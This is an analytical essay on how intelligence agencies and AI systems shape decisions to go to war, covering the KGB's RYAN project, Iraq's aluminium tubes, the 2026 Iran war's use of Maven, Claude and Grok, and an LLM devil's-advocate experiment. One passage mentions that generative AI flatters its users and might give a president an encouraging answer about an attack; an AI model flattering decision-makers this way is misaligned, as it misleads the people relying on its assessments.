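In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, tried to detect preparations for a surprise American nuclear attack. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, launched the effort in May 1981 as Project RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes the project as the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history.

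Part of the work used a computer model that the KGB had run since 1979. American intelligence later pieced together an account of it from secret sources. About 200 KGB employees reportedly updated some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, and the program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 per cent and dangerously exposed below 40. By 1984 the figure was 45. The KGB sent monthly results to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

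KGB officers abroad also watched for warning signs. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer examine files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which worked with the KGB on the project. The files include a catalogue of 292 signs, many involving activity around government buildings in Washington, including the White House car park. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming signs even if they doubted them. Headquarters became alarmed by the reports it had ordered and demanded more.

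It is not clear that the officers' reports ever entered RYAN's computer model, although people often describe RYAN as a computer that turned them into a war warning. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recorded in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) that three years after the project began, the KGB was still planning the technology to evaluate incoming reports in real time. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no evidence in the Stasi files that anyone had given the 292 signs numerical weights. The weights in the American account may therefore belong only to the model that compared the two countries' power.

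Even without that link, the project shows how an agency can shape a system and benefit from it. In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer model, and the Politburo approved one. By 1984 the KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYAN. The KGB also chose which question the system would address. Erich Mielke, the East German minister for state security, repeatedly asked for more attention to other ways a war might start, such as a crisis in Central Europe. According to Fischer, the Soviets ignored him.

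The KGB saw some of the dangers. Wolf's note mentions a worry that many signs could mislead the analysts. Officers abroad received only tasks based on the catalogue, not the catalogue itself, partly to stop them from sending boilerplate. Andropov had doubts about the threat. He told Mielke in May 1981 that the United States "is preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war", though he added that he might be wrong.

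A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters that headquarters had asked for the reports. Suppose a sign appears 90 per cent of the time when an enemy is preparing to attack and 30 per cent of the time when it is not. A reliable report of that sign should triple the odds of an attack, because 0.9/0.3 = 3. Ten independent reports of different signs, each equally strong evidence, would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If the odds started at 1 to 10,000, they would become almost 6 to 1 in favour of an attack.

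Now suppose that officers who see nothing still report a sign 70 per cent of the time, because headquarters wants to hear about one. The chances of a report are then:

- If an attack is coming: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97
- If no attack is coming: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79

Each report should now multiply the odds of an attack by only 0.97/0.79, or 1.23. Ten reports should therefore multiply them by about 8, which still leaves the odds below 1 to 1,000. A program that kept tripling the odds for each report would put the chance of an attack at 86 per cent.

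A modern AI system could read every report overnight and check whether the White House car park had been just as full in quieter months. It might also detect that officers in different cities were using the same phrases. But it could not correct for the pressure on those officers unless someone told it about the pressure or asked it to look for it, and the people best able to do that worked for the agency applying the pressure. Officers could also use a model to write their monthly reports, which would make the padding more convincing.

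It is hard to say how close RYAN brought anyone to war. American intelligence found no sign that the Politburo tied the computer model to military plans. Schaefer suggests that the anxiety it fed may even have contributed to the Soviet turn towards disarmament under Mikhail Gorbachev. The monthly reports on signs of a nuclear attack continued until at least April 1989, when the two superpowers were already destroying missiles under a treaty.

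American agencies had trouble passing on what they learned. In 1988 analysts concluded that the Soviet fear had been real, but put the finding in a restricted annex that few policymakers could read. A more widely circulated estimate from the same year repeated the older doubts.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were for rockets. By May these specialists had found that Iraq had earlier bought tubes with the same diameter and wall thickness for an 81-millimetre rocket. The walls were also more than three times as thick as those in the 1950s centrifuge design that the CIA compared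 them to.

The CIA's view prevailed in the joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, in which most of the intelligence agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the American-led invasion in 2003, investigators concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

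The CIA's control of its own papers helped it win the argument. Between July 2001 and July 2002 it produced at least nine more assessments that discussed the tubes. Most went only to senior policymakers, so the Energy Department's specialists could not read them and object. The director of central intelligence later told senators he had not known about the dispute until September 2002. That month members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an estimate at short notice, and officials took its majority view on the tubes from a CIA paper. The paper relied partly on outside contractors. They had received the CIA's file on the tubes, discussed it with no other agency and backed the CIA's view a day later.

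The CIA did have some expert support. In *Case Study: Iraq*, a presidential commission on the intelligence failure found that the Army's specialists on conventional weapons had also judged the tubes to be poor material for rockets, which made the CIA's analysts more confident. However, the Army centre's Iraq analyst later told Senate investigators that he had not known the specifications of the Italian rocket Iraq was copying and had not read the Energy Department's papers.

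The Energy Department agreed with the CIA that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but based that judgement on other evidence, such as attempts to buy magnets. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the wider conclusion. The agencies that sided with the CIA on the tubes included the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyses satellite images. A reader who saw the words "most agencies" could easily have overestimated how many centrifuge experts agreed.

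The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts. It blamed them partly for concentrating on whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges, which drew attention away from the evidence that the tubes were better suited to rockets. The analysts treated Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. They also argued that Iraq was paying too much for an ordinary rocket part, but Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* notes that an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department a higher price than the one Iraq negotiated.

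A language model with access to every agency's files could probably have matched the tubes to the Iraqi rocket within minutes and found the mistake about the wall thickness. It might also have pointed out that the Army's assessment did not address the Energy Department's evidence. But the CIA would have had little reason to make its own system give a rival agency's papers more prominence than CIA analysts did. If someone had asked that system whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges, it would have correctly answered yes, as the Energy Department did.

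AI would also have done little to change what the leaders already expected. The estimate included the objections from the Energy and State departments, but administration officials played them down, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Five weeks before the estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney had said publicly that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The administration was already arguing for war, and the tubes strengthened its case.

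Agencies do not always err in that direction. Before the 1991 Gulf War they underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and the commission found that remembering this made analysts more willing to believe the worst in 2002. An AI system that learned from those earlier corrections might have drawn the same lesson.

### One dominant system or several rival ones

Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the departments with the most money to build the best AI systems, which would strengthen defence ministries. Erskine and Miller expect rival agencies to bring competing systems, which might give a leader conflicting assessments. Their prediction concerns decisions to use nuclear weapons, but agencies protect their roles just as strongly before a conventional war. Nobody has yet tested either prediction on real systems.

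The US Defense Department's budget is more than ten times the State Department's, but a commercial language model costs very little compared with military equipment, so the State Department can buy much the same one. Secret information is harder to get, and it belongs to the agencies that run the satellites and intercept the messages. A large budget therefore probably gives an agency more of an advantage in data than in the quality of its model. Nor does it guarantee good judgement. The State Department's intelligence bureau was one of the smallest agencies in the dispute over Iraq, and its overall judgement was closest to the truth.

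The KGB dominated RYAN and had the East Germans revise their list of warning signs to match its own. In 2002 several agencies made competing assessments, but the estimate gave most weight to one of them. Both predictions could therefore be right about different stages. Agencies might run rival systems, and officials might then combine the results into a single majority view with the objections in a box. This seems most likely where a government has enough staff to reconcile the assessments. A National Security Council staff as small as the one Curlee describes might just pass on the contradictions, or whichever assessment arrived first.

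A dominant defence ministry would not necessarily lead to more wars. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts found that American military advisers were generally no keener than civilians to begin an intervention, and had most influence when they advised against one. Once an intervention had begun, they tended to want more force. If a defence ministry's AI reflected those views, its advice might do more to widen a conflict than to start one.

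Relying mainly on one department's AI might also make leaders too sure of themselves. In a 2022 article, Robert Schub examined more than 5,400 American crisis documents from the Cold War and found that diplomats were more likely to provide information about an adversary's politics, and defence officials about its forces. Forces are easier to count than intentions, so a president who relied mainly on the Pentagon's system might get precise answers about whether a strike would hit its target but hear too little about how uncertain the adversary's response was.

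A dominant system would make groupthink worse by giving everyone the same reason to agree. It might help a group with polythink reach a decision, because the members would at least argue from the same estimate. But they might also accept a bad estimate just to end the argument, as some participants in Chiang and colleagues' experiment did.

Rival AI systems could help a group that agrees too easily. If the Treasury's forecast contradicts the Pentagon's, everyone can see the disagreement before any adviser has to risk raising it. But in a cabinet already divided, each faction could use its own system to support what it already wanted. The president might then choose the most agreeable forecast or give up on all of them.

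### Institutions that let agencies check each other

Rivalry between agencies can be useful if they can see and challenge each other's evidence, but only some governments arrange this. In *An Institutional Theory of Miscalculation*, the political scientist Tyler Jost (2024) argues that leaders moving toward war face a trade-off between good information and political security. An institution that brings agencies into the decision can correct a leader's mistakes, but it also gives officials knowledge and influence that they can use against the leader. Some leaders accept worse advice to be more politically secure.

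*Decision-Making During International Crisis* applies Jost's framework to six American crises, including the Berlin blockade and the Korean War. The framework distinguishes institutions by how well the government can search for information and whether its agencies share what they find. Integrated institutions search well and share information. In siloed institutions, agencies inform the leader but do not check each other's claims. Fragmented institutions largely exclude the agencies from the decision.

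Jost tested the theory with an original data set covering many countries and with detailed histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. According to Columbia University's China and the World Program, he concludes that competition between bureaucracies produces better information, and that miscalculation often results from how leaders resolve the trade-off.

These findings are weaker than those of an experiment because leaders choose their own institutions. A cautious leader may both consult widely and avoid reckless wars, which would make it look as if the consultation prevented the wars. The case histories reduce this problem but cannot remove it. Better information also does not always lead to peace, since a leader who correctly expects an easy victory may be more willing to attack.

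The dispute over the tubes shows that a formal procedure for bringing agencies together is not enough. The United States had one, and the agencies met to discuss the draft estimate in September 2002, but by then the CIA had been sending its own papers to senior officials for more than a year. An AI system could create the same problem if one department sent the system's outputs straight to the president and the others saw them only at the final meeting. Giving the other departments the underlying data and the exact question put to the system would help more than giving each of them its own chatbot.

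AI could also make the trade-off look easier than it is. A leader who distrusts the foreign ministry might hope to get expert advice from a model without giving any diplomat more influence. But the model would still need reports from embassies and spies, and the officials who write those reports would have less chance to point out that it had misread them.

### The companies and the people in between

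Private companies build most of the models that agencies would use. Erskine and Miller describe several deals in late 2024. Anthropic made its Claude models available to US defence and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. Meta opened its Llama models to national security agencies, and Scale AI built a version of Llama that it promoted for planning military operations. OpenAI partnered with the defence company Anduril.

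If several agencies build on the same few models, their systems' advice will differ mainly because each agency supplied different data and instructions. A company could also change the advice in several departments at once by updating its model, without anyone in government deciding to change it.

Companies have their own interests in this contest. Erskine and Miller suggest that war has arguably become part of the technology industry's business model. That is hard to show, because a company can make money from war-planning software whether or not a war follows. Erskine and Miller have better evidence that companies use talk of an AI race with China for commercial ends. OpenAI and Google, for example, cited American competitiveness when they lobbied for the right to train models on copyrighted material.

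The company that built a model may also have less say over its use than the company that adapts it. Meta's public rules prohibited military use of Llama, but Meta let its defence partners apply their own looser policies.

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) uses the term "integrators" for the people who fit an AI system into a government's existing procedures, including project managers, engineers, lawyers and interface designers. They need to explain to developers what the officials using the system do, and to those officials what its outputs mean. They might decide which databases the model can search, or whether the screen shows a range of probabilities or only one number. An agency that wanted to tilt an assessment could do it through such choices, and a cabinet secretary would probably never hear about them.

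Working without integrators also has dangers. Müller and colleagues cite the senior American officials who discussed an upcoming military operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal in 2025. One official's phone had stored a journalist's number under someone else's name, so the journalist ended up in the group and could read the whole discussion. The encryption worked, but nobody had checked whether an ordinary phone was suitable for that conversation.

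Integrators also struggle to tell whether their work has succeeded. Müller and colleagues contrast AI advice with encryption, where the user knows what the tool should do and an enemy who reads the message can reveal a failure by acting on it. If a government launches a pre-emptive strike because an AI system interpreted troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can know for certain what would have happened without the strike, so the agency that owns the system can keep claiming that it was right.

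Smaller predictions, such as whether a particular fleet will leave port by Friday, are easier to check. Other agencies could use a long record of these to compare the rival systems before a crisis. The comparison would expose a system that was often wrong about simpler things, though it would not show which system best predicts a war. The agencies would need every forecast each system had made, including the ones its owner chose not to send to the president.

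## AI in the staff work behind a decision, and the 2026 war with Iran

When staff use a model to write the summaries, estimates and options papers that a cabinet reads, the model helps shape the decision without recommending anything. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They are writing about commanders who choose targets, but a president who picks from a list of options is in much the same position.

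US military staff already use AI models routinely in office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026, according to congressional testimony by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The platform had also deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, some of which search federal law or give guidance on the law of armed conflict. A little over 30,000 people, or about one user in 40, had received training. None of this shows that anyone used GenAI.mil to work on a paper about going to war.

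Governments have tried AI estimates too. Between 2019 and 2021, American special forces intelligence officers in Afghanistan tested Raven Sentry, a system that looked for links between past attacks and public information such as weather, news reports and social media posts. It reportedly predicted attacks with 70 per cent accuracy. Rhombus Power, a consultancy, claims that its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. Neither claim means much without the number of false alarms, and the second comes from the company that sells the models.

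### What a staff produces besides papers

A State Department official who has to write two pages on how Iran would respond to an air campaign would normally call several people first. A Treasury colleague might point out that insurers will stop covering oil tankers long before Iran lays a mine. Someone at the Pentagon might object to a whole paragraph and ask for a note recording the objection. An AI model could produce two equally polished pages in a few minutes without any of those conversations, and the president would see no difference between the two versions.

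People raise some objections by telephone that they would not put in writing, and a model cannot find those in the files. Written objections are more useful afterwards. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the Energy and State departments recorded their disagreement about the aluminium tubes, which helped investigators see who had been right and why. If the agencies had all edited one AI draft, they might have produced a compromise that did not show who had disagreed.

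*Why AI won't save your records program* (2026), an IDM trade article about record-keeping in offices generally, argues that staff focus on getting the work done and rarely think about leaving evidence. The records needed to explain an AI-assisted decision may therefore never exist, and without them the organisation cannot account for what it did.

But software can keep a log more easily than people can. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve logs and the model's written reasoning, and to make a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI helps to choose targets. They point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems. An inquiry would learn more from a log of every question and answer than from an unrecorded telephone call, but it would not learn whether the official believed the answer, or what the Treasury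 colleague would have said.

Staff also provide institutional memory. Most National Security Council staff are on loan from other agencies for one or two years, and Curlee estimates that they need 12 to 18 months to learn, for example, how the Treasury writes sanctions that will survive a court challenge. By that estimate, some leave soon after learning the job, so the council depends on experienced staff overlapping with new ones. Curlee adds that this knowledge is in no manual, which would make it hard for a model to learn from documents.

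The White House ended that overlap on 22 January 2025, when it told 160 of these officials to clear their desks. Other agencies could not work out whom to call. Some of Trump's own appointees waited days or weeks for access to vital intelligence because the people who could have helped them had gone. An AI model with access to every old memorandum could have helped the newcomers learn what their predecessors had argued about, but it could not have given anyone a security clearance.

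### Learning from one war and judging the next

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international politics, and the sociologist Jenny Davis think the effects could also weaken a state's ability to learn. They say a state learns when it reflects on what it did and then changes its procedures, so that the lesson remains after the people who drew it have left. Their example is Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful alternatives, and officials then reviewed how advice reaches ministers.

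Erskine and Davis expect AI to obstruct this kind of learning once a government has built it into many stages of a decision. Information takes new routes, which breaks the old lines of responsibility, at least for a time. Some steps become impossible to explain afterwards. Officials may come to see checking as redundant and stop allowing time for it. Because the systems learn from past data, they tend to carry old assumptions forward. A state that cannot examine its own decisions would also respond less to foreign criticism, so Erskine and Davis fear it would pay less attention to the international rules that restrain war.

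They present this as a risk for others to investigate and offer no measurements. The point about unexplained steps seems the strongest, since an inquiry like Britain's relies on documents and witnesses, and could not learn from either why a model gave a particular answer. The point about old assumptions is weaker. People carry them forward too, as American analysts did in 2002 when they remembered having underestimated Iraq in 1991, and a language model will describe an unprecedented scenario if asked. Governments can also lose institutional memory without AI, as the US government did in one afternoon in 2025.

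The philosopher Karina Vold looks for possible benefits of AI and leaves readers to weigh them against the risks. Leaders considering war depend on senior commanders to tell them what force can achieve. Interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and staff officers suggest that commanders rely heavily on professional judgement and intuition. Vold thinks AI could sharpen that intuition by ranking possible courses of action, drawing diagrams that help a commander picture the situation, and warning of exhaustion, perhaps through a watch that tracks sleep and heart rate.

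The watch is the easiest of these to defend, because tired people often don't notice how tired they are. Ranking the options could do harm if it leads commanders to develop fewer of them. The US Army handbook that Vold cites recommends developing a single option only when time is very short, and groups deciding on war already tend to consider too few. Nobody gets much practice at starting wars, and Vold accepts that good intuition needs long practice in a setting where it is safe to fail.

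### Who decided to attack Iran

The United States and Israel began a full air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Ynet's *How Trump's gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that is the best public account of how Trump prepared for it. Trump relied on a small circle that included Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, and the envoy Steve Witkoff. Military planners had no part in the pre-war discussions and then suddenly had to move American forces to the Middle East.

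Witkoff and Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, were leading the negotiations with Iran while also handling Ukraine and Gaza, according to the Middle East Institute. Defense One (2026) reported in March that the National Security Council had "hardly been seen".

By all accounts the council's staff had shrunk, but the figures vary. CNN's sources described a cut from about 200 people to less than half that. Iran International's *Trump kept diplomats in dark on Iran strikes* (2025) reports that the Wall Street Journal put the staff at under 150 in August 2025. A source told Michigan Public (2025) that the cuts would return the council to roughly its size at the end of Trump's first term, which Curlee gives as about 119 policy staff. Curlee's figure for the reduced staff, fewer than 50 policy experts, is the lowest. Some of these counts probably include administrative staff and others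 do not.

Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, defended the arrangement to the Journal as "a top-down approach". Alexander Gray, chief of staff of the council in Trump's first term, told NOTUS that its job is to coordinate, which "doesn't require this huge staff". Two of the former officials who criticised the Iran planning to CNN also accepted that a small council can act faster in a crisis. A large staff does not guarantee good planning either. George W. Bush had about 204 policy staff, Curlee notes, but Vice President Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld often bypassed them, and the planning for post-war Iraq failed.

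The most important objection concerned the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. Curlee writes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned Trump before the attack that Iran was likely to close it. Iran did, and CNN later reported that the White House had "significantly underestimated" its willingness to do so. Raw Story's *Trump's ignored warnings, beaming applause and private fuming exposed* (2026), which also summarises other reporting, describes how Trump heard explicit warnings days before the war and disregarded them. Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned over the war after it had begun, in March.

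These accounts differ on who was at fault. One former official told CNN that people feared bringing the president bad news, yet the Joint Chiefs evidently brought some. Kent has since blamed the advisers, and said in November that Trump should dismiss them, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump official claims president is being misled by his own team* (2026). Curlee had left the government nearly 11 months before the attack and is relying on others here. Most of the remaining witnesses are anonymous former officials who spoke once the war was going badly. The warning about Hormuz is the best-supported part of these accounts, partly because Pentagon wargames had been predicting a closure for decades.

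Some of the failures were in routine staff work. About half a million Americans were living in the region, but the State Department did not urge them to leave until two days after the strikes began, when airlines could no longer fly them out. A model asked for a checklist would surely have listed evacuation, tankers and allied governments, but someone would still have needed the authority and time to charter the aircraft.

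### Maven, Claude and Grok

American officials have described in some detail how the military used AI against Iran, and their accounts are about the fighting. The main system was the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir's software and combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike about 13,000 targets within weeks, and had cut the time needed for targeting "from days into seconds".

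Maven began in 2017 as a project to search drone footage and later adopted Anthropic's Claude. At the end of February 2026, the government ended its contracts with Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, officials had to acknowledge that the military was still using Claude in the war, according to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News.

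The role of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, became public through a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over gas turbines that power one of its data centres. On 15 June the government asked the court to dismiss the case. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) argued that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations. In a sworn statement supporting the motion, Stanley said that the Pentagon relies on a government version of Grok inside Maven. He added that Maven had enabled American forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

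Common Dreams and others credited those strikes to Grok. Stanley himself credited Maven's "workflows", and he gave no dates for Grok's use, as Spill points out. If the 96 hours were the first four days of the war, Claude may have done much of the work that headlines credited to Grok. Stanley also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, since he was helping to protect its electricity. Even so, he did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*.

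In one passage of his May testimony, Stanley said the AI system Maven gave decision-makers a shared view of the operation, from operators in the field up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president. He was describing how they ran the campaign. He did not say that Trump looked at Maven before ordering the campaign, or that anyone used Maven to predict what Iran would do.

No public evidence shows that AI informed the decision to start the war, but it may have made the military option more attractive by making a larger first strike possible. Forces that hit more than 1,000 targets in a day must have picked most of them in advance, and the military was already using Maven before 28 February. A plan for a thousand strikes on the first day probably seems more decisive than a plan for a hundred, regardless of what the software predicted about Iran's reaction. This is inference, because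 the plan remains secret.

The lack of evidence is also only weak evidence that AI played no part. So many people use GenAI.mil that somebody may well have drafted part of a pre-war paper with it, and the paper's readers might never have known. Congress has not pressed the point either. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask about AI's role in choosing targets, assessing intelligence and making legal judgements, but they asked about its role "during Operation Epic Fury", the campaign itself, not in the decision to launch it.

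### Fast strikes and strategic success

By November the war had no end in sight. The first strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, but his son now led the country, and Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. The strait was effectively closed. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes an explanation from Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment. Feldstein thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when they turned out to be wrong.

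This is a fairly convincing description of how officials talked once the war had begun. In May, after listing the number of targets and the time saved, Stanley told Congress, "The question now is not whether it works". He meant the software, and he may be right about that, but he gave no other measure of success in the statement. By July, Iran had not given in, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

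It is much less convincing as an explanation of why Trump attacked. Leaders would have had to believe in February that AI-assisted bombing would win quickly, and no published paper or remark shows that they did. Cooper's praise for AI that lets leaders make "smarter decisions faster" dates from March. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, but that was a plan for the whole department. The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the same month may have raised the administration's confidence more than any software did. Curlee thinks the operation's military success hid how little planning there had been for what came next.

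Generals also made this mistake long before AI. O'Connor notes that American leaders made similar remarks about running out of targets in Korea and Afghanistan. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts Iran as another failure of strategic air power, this time assisted by AI. The former officials in O'Connor's article think the AI systems mostly did what their designers intended, so the article places less blame on AI than its headline suggests.

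Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Media reports have variously blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Nearly nine months later, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. That failure concerns how the war was fought, but it is also the kind of missing review that worries Erskine and Davis.

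### Would a chatbot have given better advice?

In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal, a scholar of conflict at Tufts University, describes asking the AI model Claude for a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president on joining Israel in an attack on Iran. The memo was to use only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. Claude took about four minutes to write it.

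The memo predicted that Iran would close the strait at once, activate its allied militias and strike American and Gulf facilities. It also warned that Israel might accept a longer war than the United States could sustain, and urged the president to consider sabotage, sanctions and other alternatives first. Claude gave four scenarios:

| Scenario | Claude's probability |
|---|---|
| Rapid political collapse in Iran | 10–15% |
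| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% |
| Stalemate, with hardliners stronger | 35–45% |
| A deal with factions of Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Near zero |

The memo is better than a sceptic might expect. Marcus argues in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that nobody should use generative AI to plan a war or guess its outcome, partly because it copes badly with new situations and flatters its users. Claude did not flatter anyone in this case, but de Waal had asked for risks, and a president who asked how to make the attack succeed might have received a more encouraging answer.

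The larger problem is hindsight. De Waal specified in his prompt that the attack would start with the assassination of the supreme leader, as the war did. He checked that every source Claude cited dated from 26 February or before, but if Claude had learned about the war in training or from a web search, it could have picked out the early sources that turned out to be right.

Even without any leak, the forecast is hard to score. The situation in November fits both the prolonged war and the stalemate, and Claude gave those two scenarios a combined probability of about 85 per cent, using the middle of each range. A forecaster who gave each of the four scenarios an equal chance would have put 50 per cent on those two. The result therefore favours Claude's forecast over an uninformed one by only 0.85/0.50, or 1.7 to 1, which is weak evidence.

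A fairer test would use a model whose training ended before the crisis and that had no web access. Researchers would run the same prompt many times and repeat the exercise for dozens of crises, including ones that subsided, because a model that always predicts disaster would seem accurate if tested only on crises that ended in one. They would also need estimates that human advisers wrote at the time, which governments usually keep secret for decades.

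De Waal says he does not know what Rubio advised or whether Trump listened. Trump did not need a chatbot's warning about Hormuz, because the Joint Chiefs had already given him the same one. A clean test might show that a model can match the chiefs, but not whether Trump would have taken the warning more seriously from a machine.

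## Using AI to widen the debate

Trump heard the warning about Hormuz and attacked anyway, but in 1961 most of the doubts about the Bay of Pigs never reached Kennedy. He changed how he took advice afterwards, and those changes are a useful model for anyone who wants to use AI to counter groupthink.

### What Kennedy changed

After the landing failed, Kennedy began bringing his brother Robert and his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, into foreign-policy meetings. Neither spoke for the military, the diplomats or the CIA. He moved his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, into the White House and set up a Situation Room so his own staff could read the agencies' cables directly. In June 1961 he told the Joint Chiefs in writing that he wanted their advice "direct and unfiltered".

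On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers, later known as the ExComm. At first he and most of the group leaned towards bombing the sites. By 20 October he had chosen a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down.

Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, describes how the group worked in between. The president stayed away from some meetings because people tended to recommend what they thought he wanted to hear. Members argued without much regard for rank. They split into smaller groups, wrote out the case for a blockade or an air strike, swapped papers, criticized each other's and rewrote their own. The ExComm also included Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally. On 27 October, when the president doubted that negotiation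 would get the missiles out, Thompson told him he disagreed.

The procedure may deserve less credit than it usually gets. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the tapes show that he was often more cautious than his advisers in the last days of the crisis. He also kept the most important concession from most of them. On the evening of 27 October, he and a handful of advisers agreed to promise Moscow privately that American missiles would leave Turkey. Nobody in the meetings knew that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Neither better debate nor an AI reading the same intelligence could have revealed this.

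### Real advocates and assigned ones

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a method he called multiple advocacy. Advisers who really disagree argue in front of the leader, who listens and then decides. Someone, usually the national security adviser, manages the debate without joining it. The manager strengthens the weaker side, finds an advocate for any serious option that has none, and opens new channels of information when everyone depends on the same one. George thought the method needed enough time for debate, a leader who takes part, and no major inequality between the advocates in skill, information, staff or standing.

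AI could reduce some of that inequality. A small office like the State Department's intelligence bureau could use it to search thousands of documents and test a rival's assumptions in an afternoon, work that once took a large staff. But the office would still be small, and having better arguments would not make the president more inclined to listen to them.

Devil's advocacy is simpler to organise. One person argues against the favoured view, regardless of what he or she believes. But it seems to work less well than sincere dissent. In experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than people who faced someone playing the part. Role-played dissent sometimes led people to think of new reasons for the view they already held.

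One explanation is that sincere dissent is itself evidence that a plan may be flawed. If a respected colleague risks the president's irritation to oppose a strike, the others have reason to think that colleague may have seen a problem they missed. An assigned advocate would have objected to any plan, so the others can judge the objection only by its arguments.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, cite this research as a reason to use a model as devil's advocate. A human advocate may argue half-heartedly and may worry about losing the group's acceptance. They suggest that a model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints" without making anyone feel unsafe. The point about safety is reasonable, but the dissent of a model instructed to object is purely assigned, since it would have argued the other way if the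 group had favoured the other option.

### An objector in the chatroom

Chiang and colleagues tested the idea on 350 online workers in 120 groups, most with three members. As in the team's 2023 study, the groups predicted whether real defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a private prediction, saw the prediction of a program called RiskComp, and then joined the discussion. The majority's final view counted as the group's decision.

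GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in some groups, arguing against either RiskComp or the group's initial majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or stayed in the conversation and replied to what people said. The other groups had no devil's advocate.

Of these four designs, only the one that argued against RiskComp and kept responding made groups significantly more accurate. It raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no prediction, that is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half a case in the eight that each group judged. The evidence is also thin, because the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and an experiment that tests four designs has a fair chance of getting one such result by luck. Arguing against the majority made no significant difference.

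The improvement came mainly on the kinds of defendant included in RiskComp's training data. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately excluded Black defendants with fewer prior offences, and RiskComp performed badly on them. The advocate helped less with these cases, although they were the ones where groups most needed to doubt RiskComp. A government close to war is more likely to be facing an unfamiliar case than a familiar one.

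Members of the most accurate groups, the ones with the persistent objector, gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. The experiment did not measure how safe people felt when they disagreed.

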